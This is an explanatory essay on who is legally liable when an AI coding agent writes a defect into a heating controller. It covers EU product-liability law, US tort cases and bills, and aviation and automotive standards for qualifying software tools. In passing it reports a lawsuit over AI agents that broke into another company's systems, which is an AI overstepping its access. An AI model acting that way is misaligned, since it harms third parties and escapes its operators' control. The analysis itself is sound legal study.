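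The firm might also try the "development risk" defense, which excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time, regardless of what the firm itself knew. One test below 5 °C would have found this defect. A lawyer could argue that nobody can predict what a coding agent will write, but the defense depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. It may be more useful for programs where the fault lies inside a trained model. Countries can also exclude the defense, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland has long done so. Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

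Under Article 13, the firm's liability to the family stays the same even if a third party contributed to the damage. The firm couldn't reduce the payment by blaming the agent's maker or a hacker who had exploited a weakness in the controller. The family's own fault can reduce the payment, for instance if they had carelessly failed to install a fix the firm sent out in November.

Article 15 prevents the firm from excluding or limiting this liability by contract. A clause in the controller's terms capping compensation at the purchase price would not bind the family. National law can't cap the liability either. The cap in Anthropic's consumer terms could still bind the lone inventor, who would owe the family the full €40,000 and could recover almost none of it from Anthropic.

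The family gets compensation only if the firm can pay. If the firm has gone bankrupt, Article 8 allows a country to pay victims from a compensation scheme, but doesn't require it to have one.

### Which controllers come under the new rules

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, but Article 21 keeps the 1985 rules for products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither set of rules would have covered a product first sold on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the date, though some commentary still has the old one.

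Many people who receive the faulty update will have bought their controllers earlier, and their position is much weaker. The 1985 rules still apply to them, and under those rules a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that probably didn't exist when it put the product into circulation. The firm could therefore defend itself against them with the argument that fails against the family.

Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. If product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial when it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

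An owner of an older controller could argue that the update meets both conditions, since the controller no longer protects against frost and the risk of burst pipes has gone up. The firm would reply that it meant to change nothing, and that if a mistake could be a substantial modification, almost any serious bug would turn an old product into a new one. No court has yet had to decide between these readings. The owner's fits the literal wording, but the firm's is closer to the purpose of the rule, which the recitals explain with examples like remanufacturing and upgrades that change what a product is for.

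A directive also has to become national law before people can rely on it against a business, and the deadline is 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October.

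Other countries will be late. On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry's draft and no government bill in parliament, according to Januschewsky. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a new law in November, but it would only take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). If the heating family lived in a country that had missed the deadline, the courts there would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could. If that wasn't enough, the family's best option might be to sue the state for the delay.

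### Open-source code, source code and freelancers

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If the controller runs on Linux and a fault in the kernel keeps the boiler off, the directive makes the heating firm liable, because it sold a product containing the software, but not the volunteer who signed the patch. Supplying software is commercial if the supplier charges for it, and normally also if the supplier receives personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Januschewsky, a one-person Austrian business owner who builds his own tools with Claude Code, suspects that a free download on a company's website would also fall outside the exemption.

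More puzzlingly, recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product, and its examples are media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software". The idea is close to a 2021 judgment of the Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper, which had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Source code is also text that people can read, and it usually does nothing until someone turns it into a program that a machine can run. The exclusion doesn't affect the family, because their controller runs a finished program. But source code is what a coding agent writes and what many freelancers deliver.

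Suppose the firm had hired a freelancer to rewrite the frost protection, and the freelancer had used the coding agent and sent back source code with the reversed comparison. The family might be able to claim against the freelancer, because the definition of a manufacturer includes individuals and, under recital 13, a software developer should count as one. But if the source code is only information, the freelancer hasn't supplied a product.

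Even if source code is not a product, its developer may be liable under the rule on components. Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, and a component is "any item, whether tangible or intangible", which doesn't have to be a product itself. The German government accepts that a component need not be a product in the reasons for its bill, although it was mainly thinking of digital services. KI-Codex, a blog on AI and law, reports that a legal writer called Brenner holds a similar opinion. In Brenner's view, source code is information, but a developer who gives it to a manufacturer for use in a product may still be liable.

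A freelancer who sells the firm a finished frost-protection module is at serious risk of counting as a manufacturer. The risk is lower for a freelancer who works by the day in the firm's codebase, under its direction, with its employees approving each change, because that looks like a service. Employees are safer still, since the firm develops the product through them and they don't supply anything to the market themselves.

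A freelancer who does count as a manufacturer has one special defense: that the defect came from the firm's design or instructions. It would work if the firm had written the frost rule backwards in its specification. In the heating case the rule was right and the agent misread it, so the family could demand the whole €40,000 from either the freelancer or the firm, but not both. If the firm pays, it can normally try to recover money from the freelancer. Article 12 lets software businesses with fewer than 50 staff and a limited turnover or balance sheet agree with the firm in advance that the firm won't do this. Germany left this rule out of its bill because it considered ordinary contract law sufficient. Such an agreement doesn't stop the family from suing the freelancer directly, so a careful freelancer would want insurance as well.

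Businesses that write software for their own use, which coding agents are making more common, may also be liable as manufacturers. Article 4 includes people who develop a product for their own use. Januschewsky tells his readers that using software only internally doesn't make them manufacturers, which seems right for his example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT but may not hold for a business that develops its own software. The European Law Institute points to an older case in which a hospital made a defective fluid for preparing a donated kidney for transplant. The Court of Justice applied product liability even though the fluid had only been used in providing a medical service. By the same logic, a plumbing company that built its own program to control its customers' boilers remotely could be liable as the program's manufacturer. The institute thinks the court would need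 to clarify how far this goes when software and service are closely linked.

### What the shop can do

The directive doesn't affect other claims, so the shopkeeper can still sue the heating firm for negligence under national law. Such a claim has some chance in Germany. In 1968 Germany's highest civil court ruled on the case of a poultry farmer who had lost thousands of chickens after a vet injected them with a contaminated vaccine. It held that once the victim shows that a defective product caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that it wasn't at fault. The farmer's chickens were business property, like the shop's stock.

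The approvals matter a great deal in the shop's case. The firm would present its two approvals, the passing tests and perhaps a written review policy. The shopkeeper's lawyer would ask why nobody had tested the frost protection in a cold room, or why the firm had accepted tests from the agent that wrote the code. The family could sue over the same line of code and the same water, but their trial would not examine how the firm reviews its software.

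The shopkeeper would also have to rely on ordinary procedure to get the firm's records. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove fault in negligence cases about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament were split over bringing such rules back. One Green member argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Existing law already covers a charger that explodes in a house. The gap is bigger for a charger that explodes in a shop, and for harms such as discrimination or a bad investment recommendation, which the product directive doesn't compensate on their own.

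Purely financial losses are the hardest to recover. If a payroll program written with AI pays a company's staff twice, it hasn't injured anyone, broken anything or destroyed any data, so the product directive doesn't apply. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to compensate such losses in negligence claims, so buyers of business software often have to rely on their contract with the supplier.

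### Contracts between businesses

Businesses are mostly free to decide by contract who bears these losses. In September the law firm Morgan Lewis proposed a way to do this in *AI Deliverables and Liability*, for cases where a vendor uses AI to produce work for a customer. According to the paper, customers tend to think that a vendor should stand behind what it agreed to deliver, whatever tools it used, and that a security hole written by an AI is no different from a human programmer's mistake. Vendors reply that AI output is uncertain and depends on what the customer supplied, and that unlimited liability is out of proportion to their fees.

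Morgan Lewis' proposal separates the risk of producing the work from the risk of using it. The vendor is responsible for meeting the specification, testing properly and using approved tools, even when an AI did the work. The customer is responsible for its data and instructions, any later changes it makes, and decisions it promised to check. In the proposal's coding example, the vendor is responsible for a security hole that existed at handover, while the customer takes the risk of running the code in an untested environment or changing it without retesting.

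Suppose an outside vendor had written the heating firm's frost-protection code for €15,000. The vendor is responsible because the code already contained the reversed comparison on delivery and so didn't meet the specification. But the proposal keeps ordinary defects under the contract's general liability cap and makes correcting the work the first remedy. If the cap equals the fee, the firm pays the family €40,000, recovers at most €15,000 from the vendor and bears the other €25,000.

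The heating firm could recover even less. Morgan Lewis would exclude claims that result from the customer's failure to carry out an agreed safeguard, such as human review before use. If the contract required the heating firm to review the code, the vendor would question whether two people clicking "approve" on a change they had misread counted as a review. The contract would need to define "human review" in advance, because the phrase alone doesn't make clear what counts. The proposal's principle, that risk should sit with whoever is best placed to understand and control it, doesn't settle who should bear the loss, because both companies could have tested the code at 3 °C.

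None of this binds the family, but it can bind a business that buys the controller, because Article 15 protects only people with a claim under the directive. If a hotel bought 200 controllers under terms that capped the firm's liability at the purchase price, any dispute over frozen pipes would start from that cap, subject to national law on unfair terms.

### California and the claim that the AI did it

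California has taken a much narrower step. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue in its defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the comparative fault of others.

The rule was a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became section 1714.46, found one defendant who had tried the defense and none who had succeeded with it. That defendant was Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. When he claimed the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected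 this and ordered the airline to pay him about $800, including fees.

Business groups opposed the bill because they feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to who caused the harm. The committee replied that the bill only prevents a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, conceded that the bill doesn't make a victim's case easier to prove, and wanted the state to go further.

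If the frozen house were in California, near Lake Tahoe, the heating firm couldn't argue that nobody was responsible because the agent had reversed the comparison by itself. It could still argue that the power had failed that night and the pipes would have burst anyway, or that the agent's maker shared the fault. Section 1714.46 wouldn't itself make the firm liable, so the family would still need a claim in negligence or under California's strict liability for defective products, which the courts adopted in 1963. Strict liability should be available because the controller is a physical product. It would be less certain for software sold alone, since American product liability developed around tangible goods and the courts are still working out when a program counts as a product.

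## The view that the maker of the AI tool should share the liability

Some lawyers and politicians think the company whose agent reversed the comparison should bear part of the cost of compensating the family. If the heating firm pays all of it, that company loses nothing and may never hear about the burst pipes.

Much of their argument is about scale. Suppose that a popular coding agent reverses a comparison like this in one of every 100,000 changes, that its users make ten million changes a month with it, and that tests and reviewers catch 90% of these mistakes. Ten would still reach customers every month, in ten unrelated products. Each firm would see a single odd bug and could write better instructions or switch to another agent, but that would not help the other nine. Only the agent's maker could notice the pattern and retrain the model.

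In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Catherine Sharkey argues that American law has adapted to large-scale production before. Until the early 20th century, a driver injured by a badly made car usually had no claim against the manufacturer, because the driver had bought the car from a dealer. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let such a driver sue the manufacturer. Mass production later led courts to hold manufacturers liable even if they had been careful, and Sharkey thinks AI is a reason to extend the law again.

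She also compares AI with medicines. Trials can't show how a drug will affect everyone who takes it, so drug companies have to keep watching for side effects after approval, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to do it properly. Liability could similarly push the maker of a coding agent to find out how often it misreads a temperature limit, which no single customer could work out from its own few cases.

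Another argument is that companies sell these tools on their reliability. Austin Litle and colleagues, who want to hold Thomson Reuters liable for its legal research tool, rely partly on the American law of warranty. A seller's factual claim about goods can become a binding promise, and a disclaimer in the small print can't cancel a promise that it contradicts. A claim that an agent "catches 95% of bugs" might be such a promise, while "your brilliant new teammate" is sales talk. But warranties mainly protect buyers, so this argument would help the heating firm more than the family.

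### The makers' reply

A coding agent is a general-purpose tool. The same agent might work on a school website and the software for a boiler, for the same price, and its maker doesn't know how much damage a mistake in either could do. The heating firm does know, and it also chooses the task and decides how to test the result. If makers had to pay for the worst outcomes, they would probably charge everyone more or refuse work on boilers and medical devices. Makers also tell users in their terms to check the output.

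American law already gives this position some support. According to an overview of vendor liability by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a software vendor is less likely to be liable if its customer substantially modified the product, and may have a defense if the defect came from the customer's specifications.

In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Mark Geistfeld (2026) argues more generally that consumers who have been adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers don't expect it to be free of risk, so harm caused by an AI doesn't necessarily mean that it malfunctioned. If every such harm counted as a malfunction, strict liability would impose what he calls a "perfection tax" on AI. Courts may well take notice of his opinion because he leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

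This is a better answer to the heating firm, whose developers know that agents make mistakes, than to the family, who have never used a coding agent or read a warning about one. When patients object that they were never warned, drug makers can often rely on the "learned intermediary" rule, under which warning the doctor is enough. A tool maker could argue that the developer is in the doctor's position. Austin Litle and colleagues reply that the defense fails if the company's marketing persuaded the professional that the risk was small.

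Makers also weaken their case against liability when they sell agents that write the tests and review the changes. A company can't easily rely on the customer's independent checks if it also encourages customers to hand those checks to its product.

### Whether the agent or its code is a component

The component rule in the European Union's directive, which could make a freelancer liable, might also apply to the tool maker. It applies only if the component is "integrated into, or inter-connected with, a product" under the manufacturer's control and makes that product defective.

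The agent almost certainly isn't a component of the heating controller. It isn't inside the controller or connected to it, and the controller would keep working if the agent's maker shut down. In this respect the agent is like a lathe in a car factory. The answer would change if the controller sent its temperature readings to a model that decided when to heat. According to heise online's *Software providers beware*, connected services such as voice assistants count as components if the manufacturer controls their integration, and the same should hold for a model that runs the boiler.

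The code that the agent wrote is a harder case. The reversed comparison is an intangible item that the firm built into the controller, and it made the controller defective. The remaining question is who manufactured that code.

The family's lawyer would say that the tool maker produced the defective line. Nobody at the firm wrote it, and the model that did probably ran on the tool maker's servers. A freelancer who had delivered the same code could well be liable as the maker of a component, and it would be strange if that liability disappeared because the firm bought the work by subscription. Recital 13 also lists "AI system providers" among the software developers who should count as manufacturers.

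The tool maker's lawyer would reply that, under recital 13, the company is the manufacturer of the agent, not of everything customers produce with it. A company that sells 3D printers doesn't manufacture what people print at home. The heating firm described the task, accepted the result, and owns the code under the terms of service. The lawyer would add that the agent delivered only source code, which counts as information under the same recital.

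The source-code argument is weaker than it looks, because a component doesn't have to be a product in its own right. The directive also counts a "digital manufacturing file" as a product, which contains the information a machine needs to make a physical object. Like source code, such a file does nothing until a machine uses it. It is hard to see why a file for printing a valve should be a product while a file that controls when a boiler heats is only information.

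The tool maker still seems to have the better argument, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer more easily fits a person or company that made a particular item than one that supplied the means of making it. But no court has ruled on the point, and the comparison with the freelancer is awkward enough that a judge could decide the other way.

If the tool maker counted as the maker of a component, it could use the same defense as the freelancer, in Article 11(1)(f), and blame the firm's design or instructions. A developer's prompt looks much like an instruction to a supplier, but this prompt only asked for a rewrite of code that already had the right rule. The tool maker might also argue that the firm should have designed the controller with a separate backup against frost. A backup could have prevented the damage, but the defect was still in the comparison.

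### Suing over the agent itself

The family could also argue that the coding agent itself was defective and that this defect led to the burst pipes. This avoids the component question because the agent is software, and so is itself a product under the directive. Article 5 doesn't require the injured person to have bought or used the product.

The family would then have to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. One wrong line probably isn't enough, since everyone in the trade expects some mistakes and the court must consider how the maker presented the tool and what the instructions said. The family also couldn't win just by showing that next year's model gets the comparison right, because under Article 7 a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. Evidence that the agent often reversed safety limits, and that its maker knew, would be much more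 useful. The tool maker might have to disclose such evidence under Article 9 if the family first showed that their claim was plausible.

The tool maker would probably also argue that the firm caused the damage by deciding to release the code. Article 13 weakens this argument, because the approvers' inattention wouldn't reduce what the tool maker owed the family.

### Who pays in the end

If the firm and the tool maker were both liable, the family could claim the full €40,000 from either, and Article 14 would let whichever company paid pursue the other under national law. The terms of service could still apply in that second dispute, subject to national rules on unfair terms, because the directive's ban on limiting liability protects only the family.

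So the tool maker might pay the family €40,000 and then demand all of it from the firm under an indemnity clause. If the firm paid first, a liability cap might prevent it from recovering more than its subscription fees. Large AI companies don't qualify for the directive's special rule for small software businesses, so they would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

Making the tool maker liable would therefore matter most to the family if the firm were bankrupt, or if the controller came from the lone inventor with a $240 subscription, because the tool maker might then be the only one with enough money to pay them. If the firm were solvent, the family would be paid anyway, and the contract might put the whole loss back on the firm.

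### Product or service in the United States

No court has yet held the maker of an AI tool liable for a defect in code the tool generated, as far as anyone has reported. Programmers sued the makers of GitHub Copilot, but over copyright and open-source licenses. The court dismissed their negligence claim, according to the National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*. In September, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over agents that broke into another company's systems. The suit relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which covers AI developers as well as users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The same month, Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI was still an open legal question, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

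An American court would first have to decide whether a coding agent is a product or a service. Strict liability applies to products, while someone harmed by a service, such as an architect's advice, normally has to prove negligence. For decades the prevailing view was that software isn't a product, though the blog Drug & Device Law (2025) reports that this consensus is shifting. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a software-based service. If judges accept that description, it could decide some cases.

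Coding agents don't fit well as either products or services. The company sells the same agent to everyone, like a product, but the agent writes different code for each customer, as a hired programmer would. Sharkey would drop the distinction and ask whether the technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm.

The most important ruling so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), is about a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She argued that the app's chatbots had drawn him into a harmful dependence. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, so the judge treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in its design, such as the failure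 to confirm users' ages, but not for claims that arose from the ideas or expressions in it.

The judge also let the component claim against Google go ahead, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own models and helped build them into the app. It would not have been enough that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied creating any part of the app. On this reasoning, a company that sells the same coding agent to every customer is fairly safe, but it is more exposed if it sends its engineers to the heating firm to set up the agent and connect it to the release process.

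The ruling didn't establish that anyone was liable. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January before any trial, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). But in March, a California jury found for a woman who blamed her addiction and depression on the design of social media platforms. The law firm Epstein Becker Green calls the verdict in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms* a watershed, but Meta may still get it overturned on appeal.

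It isn't obvious how the split between design and content applies to code. The reversed comparison looks like content because the model wrote it. But courts protect content mainly because they don't want to punish ideas, and the comparison controlled a boiler rather than persuading anyone of anything. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against treating an encyclopedia's contents as a product, in a case about two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting it. The court contrasted the book with flight charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product.

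An earlier Florida case is closer to the burst pipes than the chatbot case is. A Lyft driver hit someone, who then sued Lyft, arguing that its app had distracted the driver. In 2022, the trial court held that the app was a product. The injured person wasn't using the app, just as the family wasn't using the coding agent.

### Losses that are only financial

Even if a coding agent is a product, American tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs outside contract) generally doesn't cover purely economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to other property. In *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), Seely's new truck bounced so violently that he could not use it properly for his haulage business. Traynor, who had argued for strict liability in the exploding-bottle case, wrote for the California Supreme Court that strict liability did not extend to a buyer's lost profits. Seely recovered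 his money only because the manufacturer had given him a written warranty.

If the burst pipes were in California, this rule would not stop the family from claiming for its furniture or the shopkeeper from claiming for ruined stock, because both are property. The EU directive, however, excludes the stock. The rule would be a much bigger problem for the heating firm. If the firm spent $300,000 on refunds, corrections and replacing lost orders, that loss would be purely financial. The firm would normally have to claim under its contract with the tool maker, and that contract probably caps liability.

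The firm is the party most likely to trace the mistake to the agent, so the rule protects tool makers from the people best placed to sue them. It also keeps most ordinary software failures, such as wrong invoices or lost sales, out of product liability. The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois to recover a financial loss, alleging that someone used ChatGPT to prepare meritless legal filings against it. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) treats the suit as a test of whether third parties can claim for economic harm, but the insurer relies on other wrongs, such as abuse of process.

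### The architectural defect proposal

Austin Litle and colleagues propose an "Architectural Defect Doctrine", which would treat the choice of technology itself as the defect. Language models generate text partly by chance, so they can produce a quotation that no judge wrote. Under the doctrine, a company that deliberately uses such a model for high-stakes legal research has designed a defective product if it could feasibly have built one that doesn't invent anything. Litle and colleagues predict that a court will rule this way within five years.

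Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, an article about the Nippon Life case, similarly distinguishes liability for what an AI said from negligence in what its designers permitted it to say. It argues that liability for individual outputs would be practically uninsurable, because every conversation could lead to a new claim.

The proposal works better for legal research than for code. A research tool can check every quotation against the original judgment, and one that only retrieved existing text would never produce a fake one. No coding agent can guarantee correct code, partly because correctness depends on what the customer wanted. A mathematical proof can show only that a program meets its written specification, which may itself be wrong.

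But a narrower version could apply to the heating controller. The developer had asked for a rewrite, so the old program was available, and it had the right rule. The agent could have found the mistake at 3 °C by running both programs at a range of temperatures and comparing the results. A lawyer could argue that an agent sold for rewriting code is defective if it doesn't do this by default. The tool maker would answer that the firm could have done the same. That may reduce the tool maker's share of the liability, but it doesn't show that the design was reasonable.

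### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill would make developers liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A business that deploys an AI system would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The heating firm did neither, so it probably wouldn't be liable under the bill for using the agent, though it could still be liable under state law for selling a defective controller. The bill would override state law only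 where the two conflicted, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill also addresses "unconscionable liability limitations", which could affect the liability caps in tool makers' contracts.

Individuals and attorneys general could sue under the bill within four years. The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law, which Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* says could raise fairness and due process problems.

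As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937*. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue the companies that develop AI, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Those third parties could include people like the heating family, who have no contract with the tool maker. The same month, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for the developers and operators of AI agents, but only for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

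### The rules the EU dropped

The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have been much more modest than the AI LEAD Act. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Businesses, including the shopkeeper, could have used it too.

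The proposal might not have helped the shopkeeper much. A coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system, and he would still have needed to show what the tool maker had done wrong. The proposal's recitals also said that it didn't need to cover cases where an AI only gave information or advice and a person then acted on it. The tool maker could have argued that this applied to a proposed change that two people approved.

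The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026, the parties in the European Parliament that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, were split on the issue. Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants new rules to cover the testing and development of AI as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the center-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

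Kokalari's reply doesn't fully answer the argument, because the AI Act regulates how companies build and sell AI and lets authorities fine them, but doesn't give victims a right to compensation. On the other hand, the new product directive already gives the heating family a good claim against the firm, so a new law would mainly help people the directive leaves out, such as the shopkeeper. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, but it wouldn't cover a defect such as a reversed comparison in a heating controller.

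## The safety-critical view that the tool must be qualified or its output verified

Disputes over tool makers' liability usually start after a loss. Engineers who build aircraft, cars, medical devices and industrial machinery have to deal with unreliable tools earlier, because they must show that a product is safe before anyone uses it. They have used programs that write code for decades, and their rule is that either somebody checks the tool's output independently or the manufacturer qualifies the tool with documented evidence that it is reliable.

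On this view, it matters little who or what wrote a line of code. A reversed comparison in a braking system is just as dangerous when an engineer writes it as when a language model does, and the same checks should catch it in both cases.

### Traceability and independence

If the heating firm worked this way, its frost rule would be a numbered requirement. The code that implements the rule would link to that number, and so would each test, test result and reviewer's name. With these links, which engineers call traceability, an auditor could pick any line of code and find out why it exists, or pick a requirement and find the test for it.

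The links are of little use unless the checks are independent. The most detailed rules on this are in the aviation standard DO-178C, published by the American body RTCA and, as ED-12C, by its European counterpart EUROCAE. In its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to show that aircraft software meets the airworthiness rules.

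DO-178C sorts software by what could happen if it fails, from level A (a catastrophe) down to level E (no effect on safety). At level A, a team has to meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with independence, meaning that someone other than the developer does the checking. Level D has 26 objectives, and only two need independence. Where the standard requires independence, the person who wrote a piece of code should not also write its detailed tests.

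The heating firm's agent wrote both. An aviation auditor would probably have noticed this before asking whether the comparison was correct.

### When aviation requires a qualified tool

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification when a team uses it to skip or reduce a check that the standard would otherwise require, and nobody verifies the tool's output. Qualification is meant to ensure that the tool gives confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces, according to the DO-178C text quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to provide the evidence.

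How much evidence is needed depends on what the tool could get wrong and how critical the software is. The table below is a rough version of one published by the testing company Rapita Systems. TQL stands for tool qualification level, and TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
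| Miss an error, when the team also relies on it to drop other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no such further reliance | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two standards bodies, lists 76 objectives for TQL-1 and 14 for TQL-5. A TQL-5 tool must be shown to work as intended, but nobody has to show how it was built.

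A coding agent belongs in the top row because it writes source code, but an aircraft maker doesn't necessarily have to qualify it. Compilers, which turn source code into a program a machine can run, could also insert errors, but the Forum points out that aerospace projects typically leave them unqualified because the team tests the finished program thoroughly. By the same reasoning, an aircraft maker could use an unqualified agent as long as other people or qualified tools verify everything it writes. If the team wants to skip reviewing level A code because the agent is usually right, it needs a TQL-1 agent.

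The Forum wrote its paper to answer drone developers' complaint that tool qualification restrains innovation. It replied that DO-330 is less daunting than it looks, since most tools fall under TQL-5 and many vendors sell ready-made evidence. That is a good reply for a test runner or a coverage counter, but much less reassuring for a coding agent, which falls under TQL-5 only if its output never becomes part of the product.

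### Classifying a coding agent the way carmakers do

ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, expresses the same idea as a short calculation. The heating firm does not have to use the standard, but the method works for almost any program.

The engineer first assesses tool impact, which is whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error, or fail to detect one, in something that affects safety. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials*, a tool is rated TI1 only if there is an argument that this is impossible, and TI2 otherwise. An agent that rewrites the frost rule is TI2.

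The second rating, tool error detection, is how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch the tool's mistakes. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence gives TD2, and anything less gives TD3. Together, the two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL). Bagnara, in *The Qualification of Software Tools*, describes the levels as the degree of confidence the tool requires, so a high level such as TCL3 means the tool needs a lot of evidence behind it.

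The result for the heating firm's agent depends entirely on how the firm checks its work.

| How the firm checks the new frost code | Impact | Detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer writes tests from the frost rule without seeing the code, and a colleague compares the code with the rule | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1, no qualification |
| A different AI model writes the tests from the frost rule, and nobody checks them | TI2 | TD2, arguably | TCL2, qualification |
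| The same agent writes the tests, and the approvers see that they pass | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3, the most rigorous qualification |

The engineer's tests would catch the reversed comparison, but the agent's own tests are based on the same misreading, so they pass. The agent's model, price and mistake are the same in every row, but the qualification it needs rises from none to the highest level.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the agent misreads a rule in one of every 1,000 changes and independent tests miss 5% of those mistakes. One change in 20,000 would then reach customers with a misread rule. If the agent wrote the tests instead, and they repeated its misreading 80% of the time, the figure would be one in 1,250, which is 16 times as high. The second model in the table is somewhere in between, because different models may well misread an ambiguous sentence the same way. An assessor who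 thought this was common would rate that arrangement TD3 too.

The method's weak point is the phrase "high degree of confidence", which has no numerical threshold. A firm can avoid the whole cost of qualification by claiming TD1, so it has a strong incentive to be optimistic about its reviewers. The claim also has to cover all the ways the agent could plausibly go wrong in that use. Good tests at 3 °C don't show whether the agent has also changed how the controller behaves when the sensor fails.

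### Industrial control and medical devices

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions in industrial equipment, and many other standards derive from it. It has three classes of tool that engineers use while developing the software:

- T1 tools produce nothing that ends up in the program, like a text editor.
- T2 tools check the program and could miss a fault, like a test runner.
- T3 tools produce something that contributes to the program itself, like a compiler.

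A coding agent is a T3 tool when it writes code and does the work of a T2 tool when it writes tests. For a T3 tool, the manufacturer needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or manual, usually from a history of successful use, validation or both. Without such evidence, the manufacturer needs effective measures to control failures that the tool could cause. For a coding agent, controlling failures is the realistic option, which again means independent checking.

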